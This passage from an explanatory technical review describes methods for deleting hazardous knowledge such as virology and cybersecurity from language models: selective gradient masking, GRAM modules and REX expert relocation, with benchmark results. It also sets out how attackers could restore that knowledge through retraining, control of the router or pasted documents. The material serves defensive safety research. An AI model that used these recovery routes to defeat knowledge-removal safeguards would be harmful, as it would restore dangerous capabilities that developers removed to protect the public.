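The method was imprecise in a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters. The team routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it damaged general ability more than virology. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two virology documents, the increases were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on web text. The damage was then greater on virology, but perplexity there was only about 20% higher than before the deletion.

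### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It works as follows:

1. Reserve a small part of every block for the knowledge to be removed. In their main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units.
2. On text labelled as hazardous, run the whole model and compute all the gradients, then set those of the unreserved weights to zero before the update.
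3. On text that is confidently labelled as ordinary, set the reserved weights to zero in the forward pass, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. On all other text, train the whole model normally.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The third step prepares the model for the deletion, whereas Cloud and colleagues had to repair their model afterwards. The fourth step makes it possible for absorption to work on hazardous text that the classifier missed.

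The second step masks the gradients of the weights, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of the activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer. To see why this matters, take an ungated feed-forward layer with $h = \phi(xW_1)$ and $y = hW_2$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \sum_j (W_2)_{ij}\,\delta_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial (W_2)_{ij}} = h_i\,\delta_j.$$

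Setting the first gradient to zero for an ordinary unit $i$ stops that unit's weights in $W_1$ from learning. But the second gradient doesn't depend on the first, so $W_2$ still learns from the hazardous text. Masking activations also cuts off part of the signal to earlier layers, which distorts the updates of weights that are supposed to learn. Shilov and colleagues avoid both problems by computing every gradient correctly and then discarding the unwanted ones. They also mask all layers, while the earlier method let all text update some of them.

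The leak through $W_2$ seems to matter in practice. Shilov and colleagues tested a version of their method that left the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers unmasked. The resulting model was better at general text, but its trade-off between keeping general knowledge and removing the target was worse than with filtering.

### Removing biology from a small model

In their main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared this with a weak filter, which dropped articles classified as biology, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Higher numbers mean worse performance, and negative numbers mean better performance than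 the ordinary model.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. It reduced general knowledge by as much as losing about 5% of the training compute would. The filtered models did better than the ordinary one because they trained on other text in place of the removed biology.

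A damaged model would also predict biology badly, so Shilov and colleagues tested how hard it was to retrain the models. They fine-tuned each one on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. This took 50 steps after unlearning with RMU, a standard method that scrambles a model's internal vectors on the target text. It took 325 steps after weak filtering, and 350 after either strict filtering or masking. Those 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds as much as in the original training data, so an attacker would have to repeat a large part of the training. However, the masked model recovered faster at first than a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, which suggests that some of its biology knowledge had been removed only superficially.

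They measured the effect of missing labels on a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second count to the first, was about 0.7%. For a filter it would be 100%, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever gets through. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

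Strict masking makes deletion more thorough but weakens the full model in the removable subject, so a developer has to trade one against the other. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model already had a penalty of 85% on biology because so few weights had been trained on biology articles. Reserving more units and letting biology update the embedding and some output matrices reduced this to 30%, but also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

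### Several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM that makes it possible to adjust how much a model's shared weights learn from hazardous text. Each block has its usual feed-forward layer, which always runs, and a small extra module for each hazardous domain. Training on text from a domain always updates that domain's module, but updates the rest of the model only with a set probability. If that probability is zero, the shared weights are frozen for that text, and if it is one, they learn from all of it.

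Researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million tokens from each of four domains (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code). Deleting modules gave nearly the same results as training separate models on filtered data. Because the modules for each domain could be kept or deleted, one training run produced 16 possible versions of the model.

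Low-rank adapters on a frozen model trained only on general text did about as well, until the team used several at once or removed half the labels. With half the labels missing, GRAM performed as well on a deleted domain as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The figure was 85% for both filtering and adapters. Even 60% is high for a deleted domain, probably because a model can predict much of a virology paper from general English and science.

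The missing labels in these tests were random, whereas a real classifier is likely to miss particular kinds of text. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. They also found that removal worked better, relative to an ordinary model, as they scaled from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In absolute terms, though, the larger models were still better at the knowledge that removal was meant to eliminate.

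### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All these methods require training from scratch. In existing models, the hazardous knowledge is already spread through the weights. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to gather it into removable experts in three existing mixture-of-experts models. One was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers. Each layer has 256 experts and runs eight of them per token, plus a shared expert that always runs.

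Their method, REX, adds eight target experts to each layer. It copies the experts that run much more often on hazardous text than on ordinary text, then scales down the originals by a factor of 0.3 to 0.7 so that they compete less with the copies. The next stage, called relocation, trains on both kinds of text under these rules:

| Weights | On hazardous text | On ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, embedding, normalisation, output head, shared expert | Frozen | Frozen |
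| Original experts | Run but don't learn | Learn |
| Target experts | Learn | Don't run |
| Router | Learns | Learns |

The code excludes the target experts on ordinary text by setting their router scores to $-\infty$ before the router picks its eight experts. The original experts then process ordinary text alone, and the hazardous knowledge they hold should fade because no training reinforces it.

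Once the model is in use, nothing excludes the target experts, so the router has to learn to avoid them on ordinary text. One extra loss term raises their share of the router weight on hazardous text and lowers it on ordinary text. Another applies to ordinary text only:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\big).$$

Here $h_{\max}$ is the highest score of any target expert and $s_K$ is the lowest score among the original experts that would run. The loss is zero once $h_{\max}$ is below $s_K$ by at least the margin $\delta$.

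The developer then deletes the target experts and applies RMU to the feed-forward weights of a few early layers to remove the remaining hazardous knowledge. Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model and subject | Original | After relocation | Target experts deleted | Deleted and cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 81.8% | 62.9% | 32.4% |
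| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 79.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 76.2% | 70.2% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 57.6% | 43.2% | 28.2% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 57.9% | 45.1% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 49.6% | 48.1% | 29.4% |

The effect of deletion depends on which experts are removed, since deleting the same number of random original experts from Intern-S2 left its biology score at 78.9%. But deleting the target experts still left 65–84% of the original above-chance accuracy in biology, and the cleanup caused most of the remaining drop. The same cleanup lowered the original Qwen3.5's biology score to 41.6% without any relocation.

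Putting the target experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raises its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, which is the paper's strongest evidence that the knowledge is stored in them. But deleting them before the cleanup had lowered the score by only 18.9 points. A likely explanation is that the cleanup scrambles a few early layers, and the returned experts let hazardous text bypass the scrambled parts and reach knowledge stored elsewhere. In four of the six settings, including this one, the target experts' learning rate was also zero during relocation, so they remained slightly noisy copies of existing experts and no new knowledge could have moved into them at that stage.

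### Fine-tuning after the deletion

REX has a clearer advantage when training continues. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each version of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material taken out:

| Version | Biology before | Biology after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Cleanup only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Deleted and cleaned, fine-tuned without target experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
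| Deleted and cleaned, fine-tuned with target experts back in place, then deleted again | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Cleanup alone provided almost no benefit after harmless fine-tuning. Deleting the target experts made the removal more durable, and waiting until after fine-tuning to delete them helped further. Jin and colleagues think the delay helps because the router keeps sending related text to those experts during fine-tuning, so deleting them also removes most of the relevant updates.

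The last row is the paper's headline result, but only the developer can follow that procedure. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the target experts and can't put them back. The third row is closer to that person's situation. The score there rose by 31 points without any biology in the data, and an attacker would presumably use hazardous text and raise it further.

According to *GRIP* (2026), unlearning in models with learned routers can also teach the router to avoid the experts that hold the knowledge while leaving those experts intact, so an attacker who controls the router can recover it. Deleting an expert prevents this for any knowledge that expert held.

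### Frozen shared weights

Path-Lock Expert's two modes still affect each other indirectly through the shared weights, and freezing those weights prevents this. REX prevents most of this indirect influence during relocation, although both kinds of text still train the router. Freezing does not remove knowledge that the shared weights already hold, which is one reason REX needs a cleanup. The later fine-tuning also updates every weight again. The owners' experts in FlexOlmo come closer to the ideal, because the frozen attention layers were never trained on the private text.

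Selective gradient masking is in between, because labelled hazardous text can't update the unreserved weights but unlabelled text can. A reader of Nardo's post expected that gradients flowing back through the reserved weights would teach earlier layers the same knowledge. That can't happen on labelled text if the mask covers those layers' weights. The low leakage in the Spanish experiment suggests that it was a small problem on unlabelled text too, at least in small models.

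However, freezing left the masked model poor at biology even before deletion, and Morrison and colleagues' experts had the same problem.

### Deletion as a test of separation

Counting reflective words or tokens only measures style, since a model can stop writing "wait" and still be able to reason at length. An ability has been deleted only if it stays gone when someone tries to bring it back. The natural standard for comparison is a model that never saw the data, both in how the edited model performs after deletion and in how much retraining it needs to regain the ability. Selective gradient masking came close to that standard in a small model. REX has not been compared with such a model, because that would require training Qwen3.5 again without the hazardous text.

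Deleting the thinking expert from Path-Lock Expert would be uninformative, because the no-think mode never runs it. A closer equivalent would be to fine-tune the no-think path on reasoned answers and check whether it picks up reasoning faster than a no-think specialist does. The result would matter to someone who wants to be sure an ability is absent, but not to someone who just wants short answers.

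Cloud and colleagues applied the idea to a behaviour. They trained a small network with two experts to move around a grid containing a diamond and a ghost. When an episode was labelled with which of the two the network had reached, they updated only the matching expert. After training, the network headed for diamonds when they used only the diamond expert. With labels for 5% of episodes, this method did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. This is a toy problem, and Cloud and colleagues caution that a network may not behave coherently once part of it is removed.

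### Overlapping knowledge

The most serious objection is that hazardous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. In REX, the cleaned Qwen3.5 scored 5.2 points below the original on MMLU. (The abstract's figure, a change of less than 3 points, compares the model with and without its target experts.) More than half of the loss came from ten biology and health subjects, where accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9%. Accuracy on all other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%.

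Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it. They argue only that localising an ability can make this trade-off better than filtering does. In the Wikipedia experiment, masking removed more biology than the strict filter and did less damage to medicine and chemistry, which supports their argument. Roland and colleagues say that clean separation may be impossible with any method when the overlap between abilities is large. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls this a deeper open problem and says that GRAM has not been used in any Claude model and may never be.

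### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A user can also paste the missing information into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is, and present it as one layer of protection among several. A reader commenting on Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong asked whether removal would still be useful once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves or keep learning after release. One reply was that an attacker might have to supply millions of tokens of virology, which takes a lot of computation, and that the developer of a closed model could notice this and step in.

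That answer is reasonable for a model behind a company's own interface. It is much weaker for models with public weights, which REX is designed for, because nobody can monitor what users paste into a model on their own machines. Removal still forces an attacker to find the right documents first, but a model that reasons well may need fewer documents than that answer implies.
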